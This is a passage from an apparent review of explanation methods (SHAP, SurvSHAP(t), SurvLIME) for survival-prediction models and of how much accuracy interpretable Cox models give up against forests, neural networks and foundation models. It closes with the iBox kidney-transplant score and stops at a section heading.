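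In a simulation with nonlinear effects and interactions, a boosted-tree model trained on the simulated data had a C-index of 0.70 and explanation curves similar to those from the true formula. A Cox model trained on the same data without interaction terms had a C-index of 0.66. For both models, the contributions summed almost perfectly to the predictions, with an error below 0.015 in every simulation. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that a model has captured the full pattern in the data.

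In an earlier simulation, Langbein and colleagues generated data for 10,000 people from a Cox model and explained neural networks trained on it. Variables with constant effects had roughly parabolic contribution curves, because survival changed least at the beginning and end of follow-up. A doctor could easily conclude that these variables matter most in the middle years.

### Ranking the variables

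To test rankings, Krzyziński and colleagues needed a model whose own ranking they knew. They simulated two datasets of 1,000 people with five variables, only two of which had a real effect, and trained a Cox model on each. For each test patient, they ranked the variables by the size of

coefficient × patient's value,

and compared this order with the rankings from SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

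| Dataset | SurvSHAP(t) | SurvLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Variables centred on zero | 0.917 | 0.763 |
| Variables centred elsewhere | 0.745 | 0.454 |

SurvLIME's low scores are surprising because it explains a black-box model by fitting a Cox model, and the model being explained here was itself a Cox model. Its settings for generating and weighting artificial patients may be responsible.

The lower score for SurvSHAP(t) on the second dataset may be partly due to the measure of importance it was scored against. One variable there has an average of −8 and a true coefficient of −0.15. For a patient with exactly the average value, the product is 1.2, which makes the variable look very important. SHAP measures importance relative to the average, so it assigns the variable almost none for this patient. Neither result is wrong, because the product measures importance relative to zero instead.

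A forest has no coefficients to provide a correct ranking, so the team ranked its variables by permutation importance instead. SurvSHAP(t)'s rankings matched this one much more closely than SurvLIME's did, and on one dataset SurvLIME's rankings looked almost random. In the heart failure data, SurvSHAP(t) put one of the forest's two most important variables first for 260 of the 299 patients. But permutation importance is also a post-hoc method, and agreement between two such methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known formula.

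### Effects that seem to reverse

Krzyziński and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with one variable whose effect reverses, three with constant effects, and one that was practically pure noise. They counted the people for whom a variable's SHAP curve was positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5%.

| True effect | Random survival forest | Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses over time | 95.4% | 0% |
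| Constant (yes-or-no variable) | 12.7% | 0% |
| Constant (first continuous variable) | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Constant (second continuous variable) | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| None (noise) | 48.1% | 1.5% |

SurvSHAP(t)'s curves for the forest showed the reversal for nearly everyone, but its curves for a noise variable also changed sign for almost half the people. Those false sign changes could come from the forest or from the explanation.

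The counting method is partly responsible, because a contribution close to zero can easily change sign, and a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The forest probably contributed too. Each split in a tree is limited to a few randomly picked variables, so some trees are likely to split on noise. Krzyziński and colleagues add that the forest was not given the form of the changing effect and assigned part of it to other variables.

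The explanation itself is a less likely cause. With five variables, software can try all 32 combinations of known and unknown values. If the calculation treats the variables as independent, a variable that the forest ignores gets a contribution of exactly zero. A small reference group can still give a tiny contribution the wrong sign. When the team repeated the calculation with 10,000 reference people, the contributions were highly correlated with the original ones. This is reassuring about the important variables, but those variables dominate the correlation, so it is weak evidence about the noise variable. A direct test would be to change only the noise variable and check whether the forest's predicted curves change.

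The nonzero values in the Cox column have a different explanation. Krzyziński and colleagues expected zeros there because the model's effects can't reverse, but a SHAP value can change sign even when hazard ratios are constant. Suppose a blood test can be low, medium or high, with hazards of one-third, one and three times the baseline, and each level is equally common. When baseline survival is 0.90, a patient with a medium result has a predicted survival of 90%, compared with an average of 86.5%, so the test contributes +3.5 points. When baseline survival is 0.20, her predicted survival is 20%, compared with an average of 26.4%, so the test contributes −6.4 points. This can't happen with an independent yes-or-no variable, which is consistent with the zeros in the table. A sign change for one patient near the average is therefore poor evidence of a reversing effect.

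Neural networks can also spread one variable's changing effect across other variables. In another simulation by Langbein and colleagues, one variable was harmful at first and protective later. CoxTime, a network that allows hazard ratios to change over time, seemed to attribute part of this change to other variables, while DeepSurv missed the change because its hazard ratios are constant. The explanations were useful for comparing the networks but not for discovering which variable's effect changed.

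In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar gap in models that predict ordinary numerical values. Some simple models closely matched a neural network's predictions but didn't capture what made the network more accurate than other models. In several cases, these simple models predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data. An analyst who wants to learn about the disease may therefore do better to fit a readable model to patient data than to the black box's predictions.

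### Patients with repeated measurements

Hospitals often update a prediction as new test results arrive. An explanation must then show which measurement mattered and which visit it came from. Two studies from late 2026 tested SHAP methods for this task.

*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) calculates the importance of each measurement's whole history, then divides the histories of the important measurements into shorter periods. In a simulation with eight variables, Nguyen and Guilloux compared the results with importance scores derived from the formula that generated the data. Agreement was closest for CoxSig, the most accurate of three prediction models. The other two either put too much weight on recent visits or spread importance across too many variables. They acknowledge that when a model predicts poorly, they can't tell whether the model, their method or both caused the discrepancy.

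On real breast cancer data, the three models predicted about equally well, but their explanations differed substantially. One explanation gave most of the importance to a single tumour marker and spread the rest across fixed characteristics such as age, while another gave most of it to two markers. The true formula for risk is unknown, so nobody can say which pattern better reflects the disease. The explanations might all be faithful to their own models.

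*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) compares the output of several SHAP methods with known correct values on simulated data. As a control, it also scores random numbers as if they were an explanation. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for two neural networks, where lower is better.

| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP that accounts for links between visits | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
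| SHAP that treats values as independent | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| SHAP applied to each visit separately | 0.0269 | 0.0322 |
| Random numbers | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

The method that accounts for links between visits performed best for DySurv but no better than random numbers for Dynamic-DeepHit. On a measure that gives less weight to large errors, it did better than random numbers for Dynamic-DeepHit too (0.0131 against 0.0195). Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned how the variables depend on each other over time. Explaining each visit separately, a common shortcut, produced larger errors than random numbers did for both networks.

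A removal test on real patients replaced the measurements that an explanation ranked highest with values from other people and recorded how far the prediction moved. For Dynamic-DeepHit on liver disease data, the prediction moved by 0.067 on average with the SHAP ranking and 0.038 with a random ranking, so the SHAP ranking did identify measurements that the network used. For DySurv on sparse multiple sclerosis records, the figures were 0.0094 and 0.0097, so the SHAP ranking was no better than chance.

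### Predicting the effect of a change

The two-factor example shows that a SHAP value can misstate the size of a change's effect. It can also fail to show the direction. Suppose two models predict survival only from the number of tablets a patient takes. Half of all patients take one tablet and half take five. Both models predict 50% survival with one tablet and 70% with five. The average prediction is therefore 60%, and a patient on five tablets has a SHAP value of +10 points in both models. With six tablets, one model predicts 80% and the other predicts 60%, so the patient can't tell from the SHAP value whether a sixth tablet would raise or lower the prediction.

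Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general for flexible models such as neural networks. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties: the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, and in a purely additive model each variable gets the contribution it would have on its own.

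Suppose someone uses these contributions to decide whether the prediction changes when a variable moves slightly from the patient's value. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of detecting such a change in any model where it occurs, and specificity the lowest chance of correctly ruling it out in any model where it doesn't. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, so no rule based only on the contributions can guarantee a better result than guessing. Like the tablet example, the proof keeps a model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the contribution any chosen value.

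This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be less severe in real models. It doesn't apply to a Cox model's log-hazard, which is linear, because SHAP recovers the effects in a linear formula. But the problem also arises in simple, uncontrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one very simple family of curves, the contribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models.

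They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of which involved survival. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to determine if increasing a variable would raise the prediction, and if the prediction depended on the variable at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the person's values sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods did poorly on the images.

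Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from survival research. A 2021 study in *Nature* examined how the eligibility criteria of cancer trials affect the hazard ratio for survival, and concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on it. This doesn't follow, because a criterion's effects can cancel out. If it lowers the hazard ratio by 0.05 alongside some criteria and raises it by 0.05 alongside others, its average contribution can be zero even though it matters in every trial. The theorem assumes variables that can take many values, whereas a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't, but this kind of cancellation can occur in either case.

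### Different methods and different training runs

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that analysts settle such disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. In their master's thesis, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Tomasson and Westerkull (2026) applied several explanation methods to survival models for lymphoma patients. The methods showed "complementary but inconsistent patterns". Explanations were more stable for models that used clinical variables than for models that used scans.

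Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a method is wrong, because SHAP values and slopes describe different things. A stronger test compares explanations with the model's behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) did this for SHAP and LIME across many models with similar accuracy. On house-price data, faithfulness, measured by rank correlation, was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where random contributions would score about 0. On wine-quality data, the scores were only 0.29 and 0.31, so the results on one dataset were a poor guide to the other. The contributions of both methods also often failed to change in proportion when the researchers changed the inputs.

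Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when variables overlap strongly, no method can always rank them in a way that is faithful to each model, unchanged by retraining and free of ties. If two blood tests carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on test A, and another run a model that relies more on test B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it changes with retraining. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

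This limits what we can learn from any single model, including a readable one. Caraker and colleagues find the most extreme imbalance in the lasso, which can keep one blood test and drop an equivalent one. Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values, which leaves equivalent variables roughly tied and makes the ranking change in less than 1% of comparisons. Averaging is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which tests carry information, but it is less suitable for a patient asking about her own score, because the hospital calculated that score with one model and the average may not describe it.

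### Credit for unused variables, and deliberate deception

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested whether explanation methods assign importance to variables the model didn't learn from. They made one variable random noise during training, then made it closely follow the outcome in the test data. LIME and SHAP often assigned it importance, although the model had not learned to use it.

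Exact SHAP values give no credit to a variable that the model ignores, provided the software lets the variables vary independently. Any credit given to an irrelevant variable must therefore come from approximations, from a calculation that accounts for correlations, or from a slight dependence that the model picked up by chance. Tan and colleagues propose checks that change the inputs and repeat the explanation, but these reduced the problem by only 1.8% on average in their simulated data.

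A developer can also deliberately hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP results, according to earlier research described in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The trick exploits the impossible people that these methods create to test a model. An insurer could build a model that uses a forbidden variable for realistic customers and switches to a harmless formula for impossible ones. Many of the explanation's calculations would then come from the harmless formula, even though the insurer would use the biased one for every real customer.

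SHAP software that accounts for correlations between variables would make this harder, but it can assign importance to variables the model doesn't use, as the grey-hair example showed. An auditor would do better to examine the model's decisions for real customers, ideally with access to its code. A company that publishes a readable formula can't hide what its model does in this way, provided it actually uses that formula.

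### Ways to improve the explanations

Adding pair terms recovers some of the missing information. For the patient with both factors when baseline survival is 0.90, factor B has a separate effect of −12.8 points and a pair term with A of −4.3 points. Because half of all people have B, removing it reverses the sign of both terms. The gain is therefore 2 × (12.8 + 4.3), or 34.2 points, which is correct. But the reader has to know how common B is and do the calculation, and a model with more variables may need terms for groups of three or more.

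Langbein and colleagues recommend the log-hazard scale to find which interactions a model has learned, because it avoids interactions that the survival scale creates. This scale is less helpful to a patient, who needs a probability. It also doesn't suit a random survival forest, whose cumulative hazard rises in steps, because the hazard between steps is zero and has no logarithm. Analysts can instead use the logarithm of the cumulative hazard, where a Cox model's effects are also additive.

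Exact calculation removes random errors, but it is practical only for small models. Langbein and colleagues compared sampling methods for larger models on four datasets with 10 to 16 variables. The regression-based method was the most accurate, but it became unstable when it had fewer samples than terms to estimate. Exact calculation also does not change what a SHAP value measures, so the gap between −14.9 and 34.2 points in the two-factor example arises even though every number is exact.

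The most direct way to learn how a prediction responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. In the two-factor example, one extra prediction with B absent gives 72.9%, without an explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough of these extra predictions, or queries, can reliably detect whether a model depends on a variable, as long as the model's predictions can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several variables may change together. In their example with ten variables, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a dependence. A computer can usually run that many, but a patient who receives only a printed chart of SHAP values has no way to query the model.

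Like a counterfactual explanation, the new prediction doesn't show the effect of a treatment, and it may be unreliable if the altered patient profile is unrealistic.

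## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

A hospital might accept unreliable explanations if its black box predicted much better than any model its doctors could interpret. Most researchers who measure this advantage use the Cox model as the interpretable alternative. Their results range from no advantage to a very large one, mostly because they chose different data, measures and comparison models.

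### A benchmark on 34 datasets

Burk and colleagues compared 19 models on 34 public datasets and asked the software's maintainers to comment on the settings. They had no new method to promote, which matters because people who publish one usually run the comparison themselves and want it to win. The datasets range from 137 cancer patients to 52,422 hard drives. Each has at least 100 observed events and between 2 and 26 variables.

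Three of the 19 models are simple baselines, such as one that gives everyone the same Kaplan–Meier curve. The rest include the Cox model and related models, survival forests and boosted models. Burk and colleagues tried up to 50 settings for every adjustable parameter and scored each model on people outside its training data. They ran the experiment twice, tuning the models once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score.

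On the C-index, four models had a better average rank than the Cox model: a random survival forest, CoxBoost and two accelerated failure time models, one of them boosted. On the Brier score, only CoxBoost and an oblique forest, whose trees split on weighted combinations of variables, ranked above the Cox model. None of these differences was statistically significant. Not all of the higher-ranked models are black boxes. In an ordinary accelerated failure time model, each variable stretches or shrinks the time to the event by a fixed factor, which is about as easy to read as a hazard ratio. CoxBoost builds up the coefficients of a Cox model in small steps, so it also produces a formula.

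The significance test ranks the models on each dataset and compares their average ranks. With 19 models and 34 datasets, the standard formula requires an average rank about four places better than the Cox model's for a significant difference. Since the Cox model had the fifth-best average rank for the C-index, a rival would have needed to finish at or near the top on most datasets. The result is evidence against any method that dominates on data like these, but it doesn't rule out one that is slightly better almost everywhere or much better on a few datasets. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

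Some black-box models scored lower because they failed to run. When a model crashed or ran out of time or memory, Burk and colleagues gave it the Kaplan–Meier score. All four forest programs failed in every run on the second-largest dataset (26,574 people), and two of them failed in every run on the largest. Flexible models tend to gain most from large datasets, so the benchmark may understate what forests can do on a bigger computer.

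Burk and colleagues also left out deep neural networks such as DeepSurv and DeepHit because they could not find implementations that ran reliably. They did not test neural additive models either. They recommend starting with a simple model and then checking whether a complicated one improves on it enough to justify the loss of interpretability.

### Larger gains in cancer research

In *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 196 studies from a literature search that ended in February 2023. They concluded that machine learning improved predictions for every type of cancer except cervical cancer. Deep networks and multi-task models, which treat survival to different times as related tasks, seemed to do best.

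This conclusion rests on only 39 studies that reported comparable C-indexes for overall survival, and their gains vary widely. A 2023 study led by Zhenyuan Ning used ten datasets of 295 to 539 patients, and its best model beat the Cox model by 0.105 to 0.285. A 2021 study led by Shengqiang Chi used four datasets of 11,098 to 181,249 patients, and its best model led by only 0.005 to 0.021. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference, since one study of 128,061 bowel cancer patients reported a rise from 0.731 to 0.898. But some of the large gains were over very weak baselines, such as the Cox model for Ning's melanoma data, which scored 0.493, slightly worse than guessing.

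Nine of the 196 studies also used all the patients to pick the variables most strongly related to survival, and only then set some patients aside for testing, which inflates results. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 genes, none of which affects survival. About 50 will pass a test at the 1% level by chance. Because the test patients' data helped to select those 50, it contains the same chance pattern, and a model that uses the pattern will appear to predict their survival. Another 13 studies didn't make clear when they selected the variables, and 11 had no validation at all.

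O'Donnell and colleagues noticed that new methods usually did best in the papers that introduced them, and that few other teams had tried them since. They suspect biased study designs, and think journals' preference for positive results may have contributed. Only a quarter of the studies assessed calibration. The review is good evidence that machine learning can beat the Cox models cancer researchers have fitted, but weaker evidence about how it would do against a carefully built Cox model.

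### When the winner depends on the measure

Graf and colleagues used simulations, in which they knew exactly how the data arose and could change one feature at a time. They modelled the simulated patients on the liver and prostate cancer trials in which they had rejected proportional hazards. The effect of treatment depends on other variables, such as age, in the prostate data but not in the liver data. For each setting, they trained Cox models and random survival forests on 500 simulated samples of 100, 200 or 400 patients, and tested them on new samples of 500 patients. Between 30% and 60% of the survival times were censored. To make the hazards non-proportional, they gave the two treatment groups hazards of different shapes.

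| Does the treatment effect depend on other variables? | Hazards | Better C-index | Better integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Proportional | Forest | Usually the forest |
| No | Not proportional | Forest with 30% censoring, Cox with 60% | Cox, clearly |
| Yes | Proportional | Usually the forest | Mixed; Cox in larger samples with 60% censoring |
| Yes | Not proportional | Forest | Forest, clearly |

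In the second row, the Cox model had the lower overall error even though the data violated its central assumption. Graf and colleagues attribute this to calibration. The forest's predicted risks of death were sometimes too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk patients. They caution that their method of drawing calibration curves uses a Cox model, which may have influenced the curves. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and it also favoured the Cox model here.

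Graf and colleagues' comparison somewhat favors the forest, because they tried six rules for splitting its branches and their main results include whichever alternative beat both the standard forest and the Cox model. An analyst with one real dataset has to choose a rule without knowing which will perform best. Real data also leave much more uncertainty. For the 474 actual prostate cancer patients, the standard forest's estimated C-index was 0.660, compared with 0.521 for the Cox model, but the forest's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.438 to 0.881.

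Most earlier comparisons of the two methods used the C-index and found the forest at least slightly better. These simulations suggest that some of those conclusions would have been different if the researchers had also measured the error in the predicted probabilities.

### Testing whether a black box adds anything

A hospital can't learn from general comparisons how much accuracy an interpretable model would give up on its own patients. *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability* (Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl) offers software that measures how much accuracy a black box adds to a Cox model on a particular dataset. The black box can be a random survival forest or DeepHit, a neural network that predicts the probability of the event in each time interval.

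One of their tests gives the Cox model's prediction to the black box as an extra variable. The black box then starts with everything the Cox model has learned, so any improvement should come from patterns the Cox model missed. Another test blends the two predictions:

blended survival = (1 − λ) × Cox prediction + λ × black-box prediction.

The software tries 100 values of λ between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the highest C-index on patients held back from training. If the Cox model predicts 80% survival, the forest predicts 70% and λ is 0.2, the blend is 78%. A λ near zero means that the black box adds little.

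The team applied the method to six medical datasets. The table lists the C-indexes, and its last column gives the average λ for the blend of the Cox model and the forest.

| Dataset | Patients | Variables | Cox | Lasso Cox | Forest | DeepHit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diabetes in older people | 5,957 | 13 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.14 |
| Death with diabetic foot ulcers | 253 | 10 | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.32 |
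| Death after a heart attack | 500 | 16 | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.20 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill patients) | 8,873 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.572 | 0.609 | 0.591 | Above 0.70 |
| Alzheimer's disease, from scans | 285 | 55 | 0.558 | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.726 | 0.97 |
| Head and neck cancer, from scans | 451 | 107 | 0.547 | 0.611 | 0.719 | 0.683 | Above 0.70 |

On the first three datasets, the black boxes added nothing useful. On SUPPORT, the forest gained 0.038 over the Cox model, but it may not outperform every readable model. On the same data, the additive-hazards model ADHAM came within 0.001 of the best black box at the median event time, while the Cox model was far behind both.

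In the last two datasets, comparing the forest only with an ordinary Cox model would greatly exaggerate the value of a black box. In the Alzheimer's data, 34 people developed the disease, too few for an ordinary Cox model to estimate 55 coefficients reliably. The forest beat that model by 0.215, but a lasso Cox model recovered 0.154 of the gain. In the head and neck cancer data, with 56 deaths and 107 variables, the forest beat the ordinary Cox model by 0.172, and the lasso recovered 0.064 of that.

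If two models make nearly the same predictions, every value of λ works about equally well, so a high λ is informative only when the C-index also clearly rises. The software also calculates p-values from ten repeated splits of the same patients into training and test groups. Because these splits are not independent, the p-values are probably too small.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues also simulated samples of 200 to 5,000 people. When the true log-hazard was a weighted sum of the predictors, the Cox model was always the most accurate, though its advantage was smaller in larger samples. When the log-hazard included curves or interactions, the black boxes were more accurate in samples of about 500 or more. For every 1,000 patients, a full round of testing took three seconds for the Cox model, under ten minutes for the forest and over an hour for DeepHit.

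### Networks pretrained on synthetic patients

Forests and ordinary neural networks are trained from scratch on each dataset, which is difficult with a few hundred patients. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. An analyst gives it the records of past patients and a new patient's details, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. In ordinary prediction tasks, such models now outperform boosted trees, particularly on small datasets.

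The standard versions cannot represent censoring, so Seletkov, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Survival In-Context*, pretrained a network on artificial survival data. They generated event times from the formulas of classical survival models and from random decreasing curves, then censored some of them. They compared the network with ten tuned rivals on 58 real datasets and report that it did as well as or better than classical and deep models, especially on small and medium-sized datasets.

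In *SurvICL*, Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) later tested Survival In-Context and three other survival foundation models from the first half of 2026. None of the four beat the Cox model overall, but the team's own new model, SurvICL, did.

SurvICL learned from synthetic datasets with a known event time for every person. For each dataset, the network received some people's censored records and predicted event times for the others. Training compared these predictions with the true times, including those that censoring would have hidden, so the network learned to correct for censoring without a special formula. Pretraining took about 72 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The synthetic patients follow a proportional-odds model, in which a person's characteristics multiply the odds of having had the event by each time. Hazard ratios therefore change over time, which a Cox model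 can't reproduce.

Alberge and colleagues collected 103 real datasets, used 40 to design the model and kept 63 for the final test. The table shows how often each model had a lower integrated Brier score than a competitor, averaged over all competitors and datasets.

| Datasets | SurvICL | Cox | Other leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 82.9% | 71.3% | |
| Under 1,000 people | 84.9% | 77.2% | |
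| Over 1,000 people | Second-best average | | SurvivalBoost (boosted trees), 86.9% |

SurvICL's overall lead over the Cox model is statistically significant, but its lead on small datasets isn't, and the two models have about the same C-index there. Small datasets make up 70% of the total, so SurvICL's advantage in a typical clinical study is still uncertain. The Cox model also did slightly better on a measure of calibration that compares the average predicted survival curve with the observed one, with an average rank of 5.0 against 6.0 for SurvICL.

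These percentages count narrow wins the same as large ones, so they don't show how much lower the errors were. Most of the 20 competitors were not the Cox model, which was the only readable competitor that used patients' characteristics. We can't tell from this test whether SurvICL would beat a good additive model, which can also follow curved effects.

SurvICL would be unusually hard to interpret, even compared with a forest, whose fixed trees an analyst can print. It has no formula specific to the hospital because it computes each prediction from past patients' records. Adding or removing some of those records could change a new patient's prediction.

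*Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (Pham, Cotugno and colleagues, 2026) adapts three general networks, TabPFN, TabDPT and TabICL, instead of pretraining a new one, and compares several approaches on 74 datasets. On smaller datasets, using the unchanged network to make a series of yes-or-no predictions worked well, such as whether the patient will have died by year one, then by year two. On larger datasets, keeping the network fixed and training a small survival model on its output worked better. A Cox model was the most reliable choice for that small model. Its coefficients apply to the network's unlabelled outputs instead of to age or blood pressure, so a doctor can't interpret them.

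Much less evidence exists for competing risks, such as death before a transplant. Burk and colleagues excluded such data, and SurvICL can't handle them. Pham and colleagues tested adapted foundation models on four datasets with competing risks and found that multi-task logistic regression, fitted separately for each type of event, ranked highest as the models' last step. But they compared these models only with each other, so their results don't show how much accuracy an interpretable model would give up.

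### Images, genes and long records

All these benchmarks use tables with one row per person. The Alzheimer's and head and neck datasets come from scans, but the models received 55 and 107 columns rather than the images. On such data, the forest outperformed the lasso by 0.06 to 0.11. For raw images, the alternative to a black box is a network whose last step is readable. The eye-disease model that scores small patches of a photograph lost at most 0.01 AUC at five years. This result covers only one disease, whose signs are small and local. A readable design might lose more accuracy when a diagnosis depends on the whole image.

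Gains from machine learning have been hard to find in gene data, even though data with thousands of variables and few patients seem suited to it. According to Burk and colleagues, a 2021 benchmark by Herrmann and colleagues on cancer patients with several kinds of molecular data found no significant differences between penalised regression, boosting and forests. All the models ranked patients better than chance, but their Brier scores overlapped with that of the Kaplan–Meier curve, which does not use the gene data. In a 2020 comparison by Spooner and colleagues, every method beat a Cox model that used all the variables, but no significant difference remained once the researchers selected variables for the Cox model first. An interpretable model may therefore give up little accuracy on gene data, partly because no model predicts very well from them.

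Before fitting a readable model to long hospital records, someone must summarise years of visits, test results and prescriptions in columns, such as the latest blood pressure or the number of admissions, and may discard something useful. In the heart failure data described earlier, with 2,410 variables, an additive model with about 50 of them came within 0.003 of DeepHit. But DeepHit used the same summary, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy both models lost by not using the full sequence. Some researchers have pretrained foundation models directly on health records. Alberge and colleagues point out that such models are tied to one system of medical codes, and did not include any in their benchmark.

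### What a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 is worth

When machine learning beats a competent interpretable model on ordinary tabular data, it often raises the C-index by about 0.01 or 0.02. A gain of 0.01 means the model correctly orders one more of every 100 comparable pairs. Graf and colleagues warn that such improvements are hard to translate into clinical decisions.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people will have a heart attack within ten years, and a health service can afford a preventive drug for the 200 with the highest predicted risk. Assume the risk scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for the people who will have a heart attack and one, centred on a lower score, for everyone else. For simplicity, the C-index here compares each person who will have a heart attack with each person who won't.

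| C-index | Future heart attack patients among the 200 treated | People a model with 0.75 must select to find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49.5 | 200 |
| 0.76 | 51.1 | 210 |
| 0.77 | 52.6 | 221 |

A gain of 0.02 finds three more of the 100 people who will have heart attacks. If the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, that prevents 0.8 heart attacks per 1,000 people over ten years. The difference is too small for a single clinic to notice, but a country that used the score for a million people would prevent almost 800 heart attacks. It could prevent as many with the interpretable model by treating about 21,000 more people. Whether the black-box model is worth using therefore depends largely on the drug's price and side effects.

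A hospital would also struggle to confirm that the gain is real. With 1,000 patients and 100 heart attacks, the standard error of a C-index near 0.75 is about 0.03, which is larger than the gain. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.01 could still easily be due to chance.

Poor calibration can cancel the gain. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, instead of a fixed number of people. In the same population, using a well-calibrated Cox model with a C-index of 0.75, they would treat 353 people, including 68 of the 100 who will have a heart attack. Using a black box with a C-index of 0.77 that halves everyone's odds, so that a person with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about 5%, they would treat only 150 people, including 44 of the 100. An error of this size is realistic, since some models that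 ignored censoring in the English heart disease data predicted even lower risks for patients with a conventional risk of about 10%.

The black box also spares many healthy people the drug, and a calculation called net benefit takes this into account. Doctors who treat at a risk of 10% accept nine unnecessary treatments for each one that reaches a future heart attack patient. Net benefit is therefore the number of future patients treated minus a ninth of the unnecessary treatments. The Cox model scores 68.3 − 285/9, or 36.7, and the black box scores 44.4 − 106/9, or 32.6. By this measure, doctors would do better with the Cox model, despite its lower C-index. Only six of the 196 cancer studies reported this kind of calculation.

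## Evidence from clinical studies and from experiments with doctors

Kidney specialists have a well-tested Cox model for predicting when a transplanted kidney will fail, leaving the patient in need of dialysis or another transplant. Several teams have tried to beat it with machine learning, and one compared it with doctors' predictions. Studies of breast cancer, heart transplants and liver surgery show how far the kidney results apply elsewhere. Other experiments tested how people use a model's predictions, mostly in tasks other than survival prediction.

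### The iBox score

The Paris Transplant Group, a research team led by Alexandre Loupy, developed the iBox score from the records of 4,000 consecutive kidney recipients at four French centres. A doctor can calculate it at any point after the transplant to estimate the chance that the kidney will keep working for up to seven more years. Some papers call iBox artificial intelligence, but *The Banff 2022 Kidney Meeting Work Plan*, a report from the group that sets international standards for reading transplant biopsies, describes it as essentially a Cox model. It has eight factors:

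| Source of information | Factors |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Time since the transplant |
| Blood and urine tests | Kidney filtration rate; protein in the urine |
| Immune test | Level of antibodies against the donor's tissue |
| Biopsy | Inflammation of the smallest blood vessels; inflammation of the surrounding tissue; damage to the filtering units; scarring |

According to *The Biomarker Revolution in Kidney Transplantation*, iBox had a C-index of 0.81 in the French patients, 0.81 in 2,129 recipients at three other European centres and 0.80 in 1,428 recipients in North America. It ranked patients almost as well outside the hospitals that built it, whereas many models do noticeably worse elsewhere.

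The score treats death with a working kidney as censoring rather than as a competing risk, which overstates the chance of graft failure. Suppose an older patient has a yearly hazard of 0.03 for graft failure and 0.05 for death. A model that censors deaths would estimate her seven-year risk of graft failure at 18.9%, but her actual risk, allowing for the chance that she dies first, is 16.1%.

Drug developers also want to use iBox to shorten trials. A trial of a new anti-rejection drug would have to run for many years to count failed kidneys, but it could compare patients' iBox scores after one year. *Qualifying a Novel Clinical Trial Endpoint (iBOX)* reports that the European Medicines Agency accepted iBox in December 2022 as a secondary endpoint, meaning a supporting measure. The agency accepted both the full score and a shorter version without the biopsy. EMA (2022) also encouraged further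 work towards making iBox a surrogate endpoint, which could be measured in place of graft failure.

The obstacle is the causal question of whether a treatment's effect on iBox carries over to graft failure. The agency's medicines committee said this was unclear in earlier advice, which *Surrogate Endpoints for Late Kidney Transplantation Failure* reproduces. A drug that reduced protein in the urine would improve a patient's score even if it did not delay the failure of her kidney. Neither a high C-index nor a readable formula can rule this out. *Landscape of current practices and future perspectives in living donor kidney donation*, from July 2026, still describes iBox as a secondary endpoint in Europe and says that a randomised study is evaluating it further.

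The American application is more ambitious because the applicants want companies to be able to use iBox to win accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach patients while evidence about its long-term benefit is still incomplete. *Transplant Therapeutics Consortium Receives FDA Notice of Reviewability* (Shults, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the full application for review in July 2025 and aimed to decide by April 2026. Both applications concern drug trials, and neither would establish that doctors should use iBox to choose treatment for individual patients.

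### Machine learning on kidney data

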